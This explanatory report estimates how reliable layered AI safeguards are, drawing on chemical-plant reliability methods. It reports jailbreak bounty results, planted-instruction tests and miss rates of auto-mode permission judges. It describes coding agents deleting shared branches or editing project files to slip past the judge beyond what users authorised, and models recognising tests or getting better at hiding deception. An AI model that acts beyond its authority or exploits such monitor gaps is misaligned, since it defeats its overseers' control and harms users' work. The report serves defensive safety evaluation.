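# Estimating the reliability of layered safety measures in deployed AI systems

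## What are layered safety measures, and what does it mean to estimate their reliability?

Layered safety measures are separate safeguards that an organisation places around one AI system, so that a harmful request or action has to get past all of them before it can do damage. For example, a chatbot may be trained to refuse dangerous questions, and may also have one filter on what users type and another on what it writes back. Each of these is a safety layer, a measure that can stop a harmful request, output or action by itself. A system's stack is the set of layers that protect it, in the order they run. The deployer is the organisation that runs the system, for its own use or for customers, and may be different from the developer that built the model.

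Estimating the reliability of a stack means putting a number on how often something harmful gets past every layer. A deployer needs that number to judge whether a system is fit to use and whether another layer is worth adding.

Engineers call the use of layered safety measures defence in depth. The idea began in military strategy, and designers of nuclear reactors, chemical plants and computer networks later adopted it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that preventing certain harms from AI may take several safeguards at once, because every known safeguard has gaps. For example, users can sometimes get a harmful answer by rewording a request or splitting it into smaller steps.

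### One request and one action

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent. First, an input classifier, a separate model that scores prompts for harmfulness, can reject the prompt. If the prompt passes, the main model receives it and may refuse because of its training. If the model answers, an output classifier scores the answer before the user gets it. The request can therefore be blocked at input, refused by the model, blocked at output, or answered. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), a test of one such filter, counts prompts under these four outcomes. The filter checks an answer only when the prompt's score fell in a middle range, so a harmful prompt with a low score skips the output check.

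Account enforcement comes later. A company can watch its users' activity for signs of malicious use and close the accounts of those responsible. This seldom stops the request that revealed the misuse, but it prevents the requests that would have followed.

The second example involves an agent, a model that can run commands and change files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case from the company's incident log. A user asked a coding agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work in a code repository), and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server. Auto mode, the automatic permission system for Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, first applies fixed rules. These allow tools that only read, and edits to files inside the project, which the user can review and undo. The rules don't cover a deletion on the server, so a second model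 judges from the user's messages and the proposed command whether the user authorised it. It should block this command, because the request was vague and the deletion irreversible. The agent then looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system hands the decision to a person.

Auto mode also scans for planted instructions in the web pages and files that the agent reads. When the scan finds something suspicious, it adds a warning to the agent's context but lets the material through. The scan is not a layer by the definition above because it cannot stop anything by itself, though it may well make the agent harder to mislead.

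Other action stacks look much the same. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) describes a common arrangement of pattern-matching rules, one or more model judges and sometimes a human reviewer.

Control over these layers is usually divided:

| Layer | What it acts on | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | The request, as the model answers it | The developer; for a model with published weights, whoever fine-tunes it |
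| Input and output classifiers | The prompt and the answer | The developer, on a service it hosts; the deployer can add its own |
| Action rules | The proposed command | The vendor sets defaults; the deployer and the user change them |
| Model acting as judge | The proposed command and the user's instructions | The vendor writes the core instructions; the deployer can set what to trust, block and exempt |
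| Human review | Whatever the system passes to a person | The deployer |
| Account enforcement | The user's later access | The company that provides the account |

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, point out that fine-tuning can remove an open model's refusals as well as add them. Users can also remove layers. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and administrators can turn auto mode off for a whole organisation. A reliability estimate therefore applies to one configuration of a product, and a deployer that changes the settings should expect different reliability.

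### Demands, misses and false alarms

A demand is one occasion on which a layer should act, such as one harmful request or one dangerous command. A layer's miss rate is the share of demands it fails to stop. Reliability engineers call this the probability of failure on demand. A layer's false alarm rate is the share of harmless requests or actions it blocks.

Anthropic tested the judge in auto mode on two different sets of cases. The judge missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions taken from real sessions and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. Combining these rates into one accuracy score requires an assumption about how common dangerous actions are.

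Estimating a miss rate also requires defining a miss. One of the judges that Yang tested sent 47 of 560 dangerous actions to a human reviewer instead of blocking them. The judge's miss rate is 1.4% if those actions count as stopped, but 9.8% if they count as missed because a reviewer may not be available. The right choice depends on the deployer's staffing, which the study had no data on.

A miss rate holds only for the kind of demand on which someone measured it. Darapaneni and colleagues illustrate this with invented but plausible rates for an assistant that retrieves documents. An input classifier that reads only the user's prompt barely helps against an instruction hidden in a retrieved document. Adding it to the model's own refusals lowers the attack's success rate from 80% to 76%. The model and both classifiers stop no attempts to retrieve a file the user has no right to see, so all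 the protection comes from access control on the documents.

The joint miss rate is the share of demands that every layer in the stack fails to stop. Anthropic published counts that allow a direct calculation. The company paid 1,053 testers to work through a coding session in which the text of one permission prompt changed partway through to a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053, including 800 that the testers had approved. It allowed 6 that the testers refused, so both caught 137 and both missed 110, a joint miss rate of 10.4%. Auto mode alone missed 116, or 11.0%, so adding a human reviewer of this kind would have helped very little.

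The comparison is limited because Anthropic was testing its own product, the testers were not protecting code they cared about, and the two layers never ran together. The testers also caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts, and a single miss rate for human review does not reflect that decline.

### The product rule

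Most deployers have no joint count of this kind. At best, they have a miss rate for each layer, and the usual way to combine these rates is to multiply them.

Take a stack with an input classifier that misses 10% of harmful requests, a model whose training misses 5%, and an output classifier that misses 10%. Write M₁, M₂ and M₃ for a miss by each layer on the same request. The laws of probability give, with no assumption at all:

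P(all three miss) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ given M₁) × P(M₃ given M₁ and M₂)

The second and third terms are awkward, because they describe how a layer performs on requests that have already beaten the layers before it. Independence is the condition that removes the difficulty: one layer's miss tells nothing about whether another layer misses the same demand. Each term then equals the layer's ordinary miss rate, and the formula becomes the product rule:

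joint miss rate = 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.0005

That is one harmful request in 2,000. Out of 20,000 harmful requests, the input classifier lets 2,000 through, the model answers 100 of those, and the output classifier passes 10 of the answers. The assumption is in the middle step, which takes the 5% rate for harmful requests in general and applies it to the 2,000 that got past the input classifier. Those requests may be better disguised than the rest.

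The best-known illustration of this reasoning is the Swiss cheese model, which the psychologist James Reason proposed in 1990 to explain accidents in organisations. Each defence is a slice of cheese with holes in it, and an accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up. If the holes are placed at random, and their share of a slice's area represents its miss rate, the chance of a straight path through the stack is the product of the miss rates. In Reason's own account, however, the holes change size and position, and some come from conditions that lie dormant for months, such as two medicines in similar packaging on the same shelf. Critics say people apply the model too broadly. It explains why several imperfect defences can work well together, but it doesn't provide the numbers needed to estimate their reliability.

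### From a probability to a yearly count

A joint miss rate is a probability per demand, but a deployer or regulator usually wants to know a frequency, namely how many harmful requests will get through in a year. Multiplying the joint miss rate by the number of demands in a year gives the expected number.

expected misses per year = demands per year × joint miss rate

With the stack above, an internal tool that receives 200 harmful requests a year can expect 0.1 misses a year, or one every ten years on average. A public service with the same layers that receives two million harmful requests a year can expect 1,000 misses. At 2,000 harmful requests a year, the expected number of misses is one, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.0005)²⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, if each request carries the same independent risk.

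The number of demands is hard to know because a deployer's logs record the harmful requests that some layer caught but contain little information about the rest. A deployer can also change this number. Closing an abusive account does not change the joint miss rate, but it reduces the number of demands and so lowers the yearly count of misses, as a better classifier would.

### The cost in false alarms

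Extra layers have the opposite effect on harmless requests. A harmful request succeeds only if every layer misses it, but any one layer can block a harmless request. If the layers raise false alarms independently, at rates f₁, f₂ and so on, the false alarm rate of the stack is:

1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × (1 − f₃) × …

When the rates are small, the combined rate is close to their sum. Three layers that each block 2% of harmless requests together block 5.9%, and ten such layers block 18%. Agents are more likely to run into a wrong block because they take many steps. At the 0.4% rate that Anthropic measured, a session with 100 tool calls has about a one in three chance of at least one wrong block, again assuming independence. Auto mode limits the disruption by letting the agent try another approach after a block.

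In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open model, and attacked it with a program that searched for prompts able to get past them. With just one safeguard, a classifier that checked prompts and answers, the attack succeeded 3.0% of the time and 26 of 100 harmless prompts went unanswered. With all seven, the attack succeeded 2.3% of the time and 83 of the 100 harmless prompts went unanswered. The difference in attack success was too small for the experiment to confirm. On another 400 harmless prompts, the model with all seven safeguards refused 398.

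These harmless prompts were designed to resemble harmful ones, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals. When the safeguards were tested separately, 60 of the 100 prompts were refused by at least one safeguard. The full stack refused those 60 and 23 more. Some of the safeguards change the instructions or text that the model works from, so combining them can cause refusals that none of them causes alone. A stack like this one is safe but close to useless, and its joint miss rate alone would not show how often it refuses harmless prompts.

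Deployers can recover some usefulness by changing how components combine. In auto mode, the judge first runs a quick check that flags suspicious actions, then a slower check that reconsiders only those. An action stays blocked only if both stages flag it. Anthropic found that the slower check cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised misses on the 52 real dangerous actions from 6.6% to 17%. The slower check can only release actions the quick one flagged, so the two stages count as one layer with a single miss rate in the product rule.

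### What the product rule leaves open

The figure of 0.0005 depends first on whether the three miss rates are right, because errors in them multiply too. If each layer misses twice as often as its test suggested, the joint miss rate is eight times higher, at 0.004. Errors of that size are easy to make with small samples, and the 17% miss rate for auto mode is based on only about nine missed actions.

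Whether the misses are independent matters even more. The joint miss rate cannot exceed that of the best layer, which here is 0.05. It would reach 0.05, a hundred times the product of the separate rates, if every request that got past the model's training also got past both classifiers. Common-cause failure, in which several layers fail for the same reason, pushes the true rate towards this limit. The counts from Anthropic's testers are a small example. If the testers had caught the same share of the 116 commands that auto mode missed as they did of the rest, they would have caught about 17, but they caught 6.

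The last unknown is how many systems are exposed. The yearly count above covers one deployment, and the total grows as more organisations run their own systems. If these systems share a model and filters, one flaw can expose them all to the same attack.

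## How do other industries calculate the failure rate of stacked protections?

Engineers in chemical plants, on oil platforms and in nuclear power stations also multiply the failure rates of stacked protections. Over several decades they have added rules about which protections count as layers, how often staff must test them, and how much to allow for failures with a shared cause.

### Layers of protection analysis

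The simplest of these methods is layers of protection analysis (LOPA). An analyst takes one possible accident, lists its causes, and works out how often each cause would get past all the protections. The method grew out of the chemical industry. According to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), specialists at a 1997 conference agreed that someone should write a book on it, and the book appeared in 2001.

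*Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, British guidance issued after an explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot, applies layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to a petrol tank that overflows. At Buncefield, about 300 tonnes of petrol spilled from one tank before the vapour ignited.

The analyst starts with the harm and looks up a tolerable frequency for it. The guidance treats the risk of an accident that could kill one person as broadly acceptable if the accident is expected less than once in 100,000 years. The threshold is once in a million years for two to ten deaths, and once in ten million for 11 to 50. If the frequency is above the threshold for that number of deaths, but no higher than once in 10,000 years, the operator must show that it has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

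The next step is to list the initiating events, which would cause the accident if no layer acted. Each one places a demand on the layers. A gauge may stick, a worker may send fuel to the wrong tank, or a ship's crew may keep pumping after the depot has asked them to stop. The frequency of an equipment fault is the equipment's failure rate per year. The frequency of a human error is the number of times a year that someone does the task, multiplied by the chance of a mistake each time. Leaving out a cause makes the answer too low, and a review by Britain's safety regulator found that earlier analyses had often done this.

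The analyst then gives each layer a probability of failure on demand, or miss rate, and multiplies:

frequency of harm = frequency of the cause × chance that the necessary conditions are present × failure on demand of each layer

The conditions are circumstances that the harm depends on but nobody designed as a protection. For example, a tank can overflow only while someone is filling it, and the vapour kills people only if it ignites with people nearby. The analyst repeats the calculation for every cause, adds up the results and compares the total with the tolerable frequency.

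Suppose a tank's level gauge sticks once in ten years, or 0.1 times a year, and each time the tank would overflow unless one of two layers stopped it. The first layer is an operator responding to a separate high-level alarm, and it fails one time in ten. The second is an automatic shut-off that closes the inlet valve, and it fails one time in a hundred.

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 overflows a year

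With the alarm and the shut-off, the plant can expect one overflow in 10,000 years. If the target is 0.00001 a year, or one in 100,000 years, the plant must cut the rate by another factor of ten. A third layer could do this if it fails no more than one time in ten. Engineers often quote a layer's risk reduction factor, which Primatech's *Layers of Protection Analysis* defines as one divided by the probability of failure on demand. The alarm has a factor of 10 and the shut-off a factor of 100.

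A second cause of overflow can increase the protection the plant needs. Suppose workers fill the tank 200 times a year and send fuel to it by mistake once in 2,000 operations. That adds 0.1 demands a year. If the same two layers apply, the total doubles to 0.0002 overflows a year, and the plant needs to reduce that rate by a factor of twenty.

### Which protections count as layers

If analysts could count every safeguard as a layer, they could meet almost any target on paper. Under the British guidance, a protection therefore counts as a layer only if it passes three tests.

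The layer must be effective, meaning that it can detect the danger, determine what to do and act in time without help from another layer. A high-level alarm, for example, counts as a layer only together with the operator who responds and the valve the operator closes, because the alarm alone cannot stop the flow.

The layer must also be independent of the initiating event and of every other layer. In the simplest form of the method, two protections that share a sensor, a valve or an operator count as one. In the example above, an alarm that took its reading from the stuck gauge would not count, and the calculation would become 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 overflows a year, a hundred times the target.

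Finally, the layer must be auditable. The operator has to know how the layer's performance could decline and what checks would reveal the decline. Operators check a valve with a functional test, and may check a person with an emergency exercise that leaves records for an inspector to read later.

Some industrial software uses a slightly different list. GE's *LOPA Workflow* lists independence, specificity, dependability and auditability, which it takes from IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in the process industries. Specificity means the layer addresses the particular accident under study, and dependability means it works as often as the analyst claims.

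*Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* also limits how much risk reduction an analyst can credit to a layer. An automatic protection that does not meet IEC 61511 can be given a risk reduction factor of at most ten. For an ordinary control system, the analyst must assume at least one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, or about one every eleven years, even if the plant's own records look better. The guidance also advises caution with manufacturers' figures, because equipment often performs worse on a real site than in a manufacturer's tests. These limits keep the estimate cautious without requiring much data.

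### Event trees and fault trees

LOPA follows only the path on which every layer fails. An event tree shows the other paths as well. It starts with the initiating event and splits each time a layer either works or fails. For the tank, it looks like this:

- The gauge sticks: 0.1 times a year
  - The operator responds to the alarm (0.9): filling stops, 0.09 times a year
  - The alarm layer fails (0.1): 0.01 times a year
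    - The shut-off works (0.99): filling stops automatically, 0.0099 times a year
    - The shut-off fails (0.01): the tank overflows, 0.0001 times a year

The last line matches the LOPA result. The line above it describes a near miss that the plant should expect about once a century. An analyst can also extend the tree past the overflow with branches for whether the vapour ignites and whether anyone is nearby. Each branch's probability can depend on what has already happened, so if the shut-off is less reliable when the alarm layer has failed, the analyst can use a higher failure probability for that branch.

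A fault tree runs the other way. It starts with the accident and works back to the failures that could produce it. H. A. Watson of Bell Laboratories developed the method in 1962 to study the launch control system of the Minuteman missile. For the same tank:

- The tank overflows if all of these happen:
  - The gauge sticks (0.1 times a year)
  - The alarm layer fails (0.1), because either:
    - the alarm does not sound (0.04), or
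    - the operator does not respond (0.06)
  - The shut-off fails (0.01), because either:
    - its sensor does not detect the high level (0.003), or
    - its valve does not close (0.007)

Engineers use an AND gate when all of the failures must occur to cause an event, and an OR gate when any one is enough. They multiply the failure probabilities at an AND gate if the failures are independent. At an OR gate, they can add the probabilities as an approximation if they are small.

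The fault tree breaks each layer into its parts, so it can reveal parts that two layers share. Suppose the alarm and the shut-off both need the same power supply, which is dead 0.1% of the time. The supply then appears twice in the tree. An analyst who adds 0.001 to each layer's failure rate and multiplies as before gets 0.00011 overflows a year, hardly more than the original figure. But a dead supply disables both layers at once, so the correct figure is about 0.0002 a year, roughly double the original.

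Analysts search fault trees for the smallest combinations of failures that cause the accident. With the shared supply, two failures, a stuck gauge and a dead supply, are enough to cause the accident, which would otherwise require three.

Both kinds of tree take more work than LOPA, but the British guidance recommends detailed methods such as fault trees when an analyst wants to claim risk reduction from layers that are only partly independent. Nuclear regulators use event trees and fault trees together in probabilistic risk assessment, which some researchers have adapted for AI.

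### Hidden failures and proof tests

The tank example used an assumed one-in-a-hundred chance that the shut-off fails. For equipment that stands idle until an emergency, that chance depends on how long a fault can go unnoticed.

MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay by a former ExxonMobil engineer, distinguishes evident failures from hidden ones. A driver notices a flat tyre at once, but may not discover a flat spare until it is needed. In a refinery, a rarely used valve can be stuck open without causing trouble until someone urgently needs to close it.

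Misses by AI safety layers are often hidden too, since logs contain little information about the harmful requests that no layer caught. The essay, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds a concern specific to AI. Developers sometimes test whether a model will deceive them, and training a model to pass such tests could also make it better at deception, which would turn an evident failure into a hidden one. The essay argues that this could happen but does not measure how often it does.

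Plants look for hidden failures with proof tests, in which staff operate idle equipment at fixed intervals to check that it works and repair any faults. *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, which Britain's Health and Safety Executive wrote for its inspectors, explains that the probability of failure on demand rises between proof tests because an undetected fault becomes more likely over time.

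The calculation is short. Let λ be the rate of hidden failures per year and T the time between tests. If λ is constant and λT is small, the chance that the equipment has already failed at time t after a test is about λt. This rises in a straight line from zero to λT, so its average is half the final value:

average failure on demand ≈ λT / 2

A shut-off that fails 0.02 times a year and is tested once a year has an average probability of failure on demand of 0.02 × 1 / 2 = 0.01. The probability is close to zero the day after a test and close to 0.02 the day before the next one. Testing every six months would lower the average to 0.005 without changing the equipment.

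The formula assumes that the test finds every fault, and HSE gives several reasons why it may not. For example, nobody can fully test a canister of explosion-suppressing powder without destroying it, and operators cannot close some valves while the plant is running. Suppose the yearly test finds 90% of the shut-off's faults and the other 10% remain for the whole of a ten-year service life. The faults that the test finds contribute 0.018 × 1 / 2 = 0.009, and those it misses contribute 0.002 × 10 / 2 = 0.01. The total is 0.019, almost double the original estimate, and more than half of it comes from the 10% of faults that the test misses.

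Test dates also affect how two protections combine. Suppose two identical shut-offs, or channels, can each stop the flow alone, and each has an average probability of failure on demand of 0.01. The product rule gives 0.0001 for the pair. Green (2016), in *Proof Testing*, gives the correct average as λ²T² / 3, or 0.00013, where λ is the failure rate and T is the time between tests. For three channels it is λ³T³ / 4, twice what the product rule gives. The product rule is too low because channels tested on the same day are all least reliable in the same weeks before the next test, even though they fail independently at any given moment. If two channels are each tested yearly, testing the second six months after the first would lower the average for the pair to about 0.00008.

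### The beta factor

Coinciding test dates raise the joint failure rate by a third in this example. A shared cause can raise it much more.

*Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) breaks common cause failures into a root cause and a coupling factor. The root cause damages a component, and the coupling factor exposes other components to the same damage. For example, sand in a pipe wears down a valve, and a second valve of the same type on that pipe wears down too. In another case, one technician makes the same mistake calibrating every level sensor on a vessel.

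The beta factor, written β, is the share of a component's failures that come from a shared cause. Suppose each of two channels has a failure on demand of p. The standard model splits p into a shared part, βp, which disables both channels together, and a separate part, (1 − β)p, which affects each one independently. Both channels fail if the shared cause occurs or if both separate failures do:

joint failure ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

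With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1:

0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.001 + 0.000081 ≈ 0.0011

The product rule gives a joint failure rate of 0.0001. When one failure in ten has a shared cause, the joint rate is eleven times higher, and shared-cause failures account for 93% of it.

Adding a third identical channel barely helps. The contribution from separate failures falls from 0.000081 to less than 0.000001, but the 0.001 from shared causes stays, because the model assumes that a shared cause disables every channel. Halving β to 0.05 instead would help far more, cutting the joint rate to about 0.0006.

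Shared causes of failure also limit the benefit of stacking many protections. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) considers ten protections that each fail one time in ten. If they are independent, all ten fail together one time in ten billion. With a beta of 0.1, they would fail together about one time in a hundred, because the probability of a shared failure alone is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. This model is crude, since few causes would disable all ten, but it shows that the one-in-ten-billion estimate means little without evidence of independence.

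Two layers in a stack usually have different failure rates, and a more general formula deals with this. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), on the underground experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, treats the shared cause as a separate probability, q_cc, with q₁ and q₂ as the two barriers' failure rates when that cause is absent:

joint failure = q_cc + (1 − q_cc) × q₁ × q₂

The dead power supply in the fault tree is an example of this, with q_cc = 0.001, q₁ = 0.1 and q₂ = 0.01. Engineers can reduce q_cc by giving the two barriers different sensors, technologies, signal paths or power sources. But Hauge and colleagues point out that technicians who maintain many types of device know each type less well and may make more mistakes.

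When two layers have the same small miss rate and the beta model holds, beta nearly equals the miss correlation, or phi, which is the correlation between the two layers' misses on the same demands. In the example with p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, phi is 0.099. Phi has a practical advantage for AI because a researcher can calculate it from counts of separate and joint misses without knowing what caused them, as several studies have done for pairs of AI layers.

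### Where industry gets beta

A designer who has no failure data can use a checklist. The one in IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, has about 40 yes-or-no questions on topics such as the physical separation between channels, differences in their technology and the quality of staff training. The total score gives a beta between 1% and 10% for sensors and valves. Hauge and colleagues criticise the checklist because a plant can improve the separation between its channels and still get the same beta.

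Other figures come from records of real failures. Nuclear operators have the most records, and organisations in nine countries pool theirs on common-cause events in a database that dates from 1994. The oil industry had little data of its own and relied mainly on nuclear figures and expert judgement.

To fill this gap, Hauge and colleagues worked with staff at six Norwegian oil and gas installations to review about 12,000 of the sites' maintenance reports. They looked for hidden, dangerous failures and marked those in which several similar components had failed from the same cause at about the same time. The resulting betas ranged from 11% for pressure safety valves to 20% for fire dampers, whereas the industry's 2013 handbook had assumed 5% to 7%. For shutdown valves, beta rose from 5% to 12%, which would more than double the joint failure rate of two channels that each fail one time in a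 hundred.

These betas are uncertain, partly because accepted methods give different values from the same data. Among the level sensors in the study, 54 had hidden failures, and 13 of these belonged to three common-cause events that disabled nine, two and two sensors. Dividing 13 by 54 gives a beta of 24%. A second method counts each event as a pair of failures, which gives 6 out of 47, or 13%. A third assumes that the sensors sat in groups of nine and gives 18%. The installations also differed widely, and some had no common-cause failures in certain types of equipment, so an average beta may fit a particular plant badly.

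*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) applies the beta factor to AI. It considers an AI agent and an AI auditor that checks the agent's work, and lists the components through which both could miss the same fault: the model family, the training data, the tools, the guardrails and the hosting. In its model, as with the third shut-off, adding auditors that share these components cannot reduce the chance of a missed fault below the probability of the shared failure. But its calculations for an auditor from the agent's own model family assume a beta of 0.90, with no equivalent of the Norwegian maintenance records to support that value.

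### The assumptions behind the calculation

These methods depend on five assumptions, and plants have evidence for some of them. SINTEF's *PDS Data Handbook* (2021), the successor to the edition whose betas proved too low, contains more than 200 pages, largely of failure rates from equipment in use. MIRI's essay contrasts the years or decades of records that safety engineers usually have with the benchmarks that AI developers rely on.

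The last assumption is easy to overlook because no term in the formulas represents it. Nobody chooses when a gauge sticks or studies the shut-off beforehand to find out when it will fail. Darapaneni and colleagues use the same multiplication for attacks on generative AI, where the person making the demand may be trying to defeat the layers.

| Assumption | In an industrial plant | Nearest counterpart in an AI stack |
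|---|---|---|
| Known demands | Engineers can list the initiating events and estimate how often each occurs | An estimate of harmful requests or dangerous proposed actions per year, from logs, samples of traffic and abuse reports |
| Stable rates | Equipment of one type fails at a steady rate, and repair after a proof test restores it | A miss rate for one fixed configuration, which the deployer measures again after any change to the model, filters or settings |
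| Failure history | Handbooks and maintenance records cover thousands of components over several years | Benchmark results, tests by hired attackers and incident logs |
| Independence, or a measured beta | A design review finds no shared parts, or failure records supply a beta | A list of shared models, training data, tools and hosting, or a count of joint misses on the same cases |
| No opponent | Wear, weather and honest mistakes cause the demands and the failures | Accidental misuse and an agent's own errors, with no adaptive attacker, meaning one who changes the attack in response to the defences |

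## How is the miss rate of a single AI safety layer measured?

To measure a layer's miss rate, a tester runs a sample of demands past the layer, labels each one as stopped or missed, and divides the number of misses by the total. The estimate may be inaccurate because the sample is too small or contains the wrong kind of demand, or because some of the labels are wrong.

### From a count to an interval

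Anthropic's reported 17% miss rate for the judge in auto mode fits nine misses among 52 dangerous actions, although the company did not publish the number of misses. Another 52 actions of the same kind would probably have produced a different number, so the rate should be reported with a confidence interval. The exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval avoids approximations that fail for small counts.

Call the true miss rate p. If the 52 actions are independent of one another, the chance of exactly k misses is:

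C(52, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁵²⁻ᵏ

Here C(52, k) is the number of ways to choose k actions from 52. For a 95% interval, the lower limit is the value of p at which nine or more misses would happen only 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is the value at which nine or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time. A computer finds both by trying values:

- At p = 8.0%, the chance of nine or more misses is 2.1%. It reaches 2.5% at about 8.2%.
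- At p = 30.0%, the chance of nine or fewer misses is 2.8%. It falls to 2.5% at about 30.3%.

The interval is therefore 8.2% to 30.3%. If a deployer puts 17% into the product rule, sampling error alone could make that figure wrong by a factor of about two in either direction.

Testing a layer on more demands narrows the interval. In Anthropic's later study, auto mode missed 116 of 1,053 dangerous commands, which gives an exact interval of 9.2% to 13.1%. When misses are rare, the relative error is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of misses, so it is about a third with nine misses and about a tenth with 100. If a layer misses 1% of demands, it takes a test of around 10,000 demands to produce 100 misses. A test with no misses needs separate treatment.

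The calculation assumes that each demand adds new information. In a test of planted instructions that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, the 720 attempts against each model consisted of 72 scenarios, each run ten times. If a layer tends to treat every run of a scenario alike, the tester learns little more from 720 attempts than from 72. Testers can allow for this by resampling whole scenarios instead of single attempts when they calculate the interval.

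### Which demands go into the test

Auto mode has at least five published miss rates:

| Demands | Where they came from | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 52 overeager actions | Real sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards | 17% |
| 1,000 attempts to leak data | Generated for the test, many of them disguised | 5.7% |
| 1,053 dangerous commands | Shown to paid testers in place of an ordinary permission prompt | 11.0% |
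| Synthetic attacks from Apollo Research, an AI safety company | Inserted into records of real coding sessions | 12%, then 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier |
| 142 unsafe actions | An agent's attempts to carry out deliberately ambiguous requests | 81.0% |

Anthropic changed the system between some of these tests, but the first two rows describe the same version and still differ by a factor of three.

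The last row comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate*, by Ji, Li and colleagues (2026). They wrote 128 requests for routine maintenance, such as cancelling an old computing job, and varied how precisely each request named its target. A fixed policy determined which jobs, branches, services or files the user had authorised the agent to touch. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142 and blocked 22 of the 111 safe actions.

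When the usual command was unavailable, the agent often edited a data file in the project folder instead, and auto mode allows such edits without a check. Of the 142 unsafe actions, 51 bypassed the judge this way. The judge examined the other 91 and missed 64, or 70.3%. The miss rate for the whole permission system, which includes the 51 unchecked edits, is 81.0% (115 of 142), so a report needs to specify which rate it gives. Both rates depend on an unusual workload, which placed authorised and forbidden targets side by side and kept live records in the project folder. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to this workload and do not treat it as a contradiction.

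The 52 real actions have their own bias, because an action entered the set only if an employee refused it or someone flagged it later. Dangerous actions that nobody noticed are missing, and if those are also harder for the judge to recognise, the true miss rate is above 17%. Anthropic also used this set to tune the first stage of the judge and to compare designs, which tends to make results on the set better than results on new cases.

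A random sample of traffic would avoid the selection problem, and it works well for measuring false alarms. About 40 of Anthropic's 10,000 ordinary tool calls were wrongly blocked, which gives an exact confidence interval of roughly 0.3% to 0.5%. The miss rate is harder to measure this way because dangerous actions are rare in ordinary traffic, and someone would have to find them among thousands of harmless ones before counting how many the judge missed.

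Benchmark prompts are cheaper and easy to repeat, but they can be out of date or unlike what users send. Trained refusals are also harder to measure because the model may recognise a test. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish test settings from real use more often, so the refusal rate on test prompts may not match the rate in deployment.

### Red-teaming and automated attacks

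To measure how often a layer misses deliberate misuse, developers hire people to attack the system (red-teaming) or generate attacks automatically. Anthropic has tested its Constitutional Classifiers both ways. It trains these classifiers on synthetic examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on nearly every question in a subject. About 183 active participants tried to obtain answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports answered all ten with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. Four reports succeeded on the hardest question and more than 30 on the easiest, so a different choice of questions would have changed the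 result.

The researchers then replayed a random sample of the testers' prompts against different sets of safeguards. Attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against trained refusals alone, 2% with an input classifier added, and 0.5% with an output classifier as well. These rates are low partly because many of the prompts would not have produced a harmful answer even without safeguards. A model without safety training gave harmful answers to only 16% of them, probably because testers had reworded the questions until their meaning changed. A better estimate of the input classifier's miss rate counts only the prompts that would have succeeded without it. The classifier let through about 2 of every 14 such prompts, a miss rate of 14%, assuming that the prompts it missed would also have succeeded without it.

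The automated test used a stricter set of prompts. The researchers combined known jailbreak techniques and discarded any prompt that failed to get a harmful answer from a model without safety training. Trained refusals alone missed 86% of the attacks whose types were absent from the classifiers' training, compared with 14% in the replay test. The two tests also differed in the guarded model and the grading rules, but the gap shows how much filtering the prompts can affect the miss rate.

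Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. It first checks the main model's internal activity with a classifier that uses very little compute, then sends suspicious exchanges to a larger one.

| | Prototype, 2025 | Later version, 2025 | Production system, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human red-teaming | About 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) | None; automated attacks only | About 1,736 hours |
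| Attacks that succeeded | 0.5% of replayed prompts | Under 5% of 5,681 attacks | One high-risk attack in about 198,000 attempts |
| Effect on ordinary traffic | About 44% refused | Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points | 0.05% refused |

A miss rate and a false alarm rate can be paired only if they were measured on the same version at the same settings. The 2025 prototype withstood thousands of hours of attack but refused 44% of ordinary traffic, which is too much for any commercial product. The version that increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points was tested against automated attacks, not by the bounty hunters.

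The 2026 result of one in 198,000 is the rate at which testers discovered high-risk attacks, defined as single methods that got answers to at least six of eight target questions. Once someone has a working method, most further requests that use it may succeed, so the miss rate for that person could be high even though the discovery rate is tiny.

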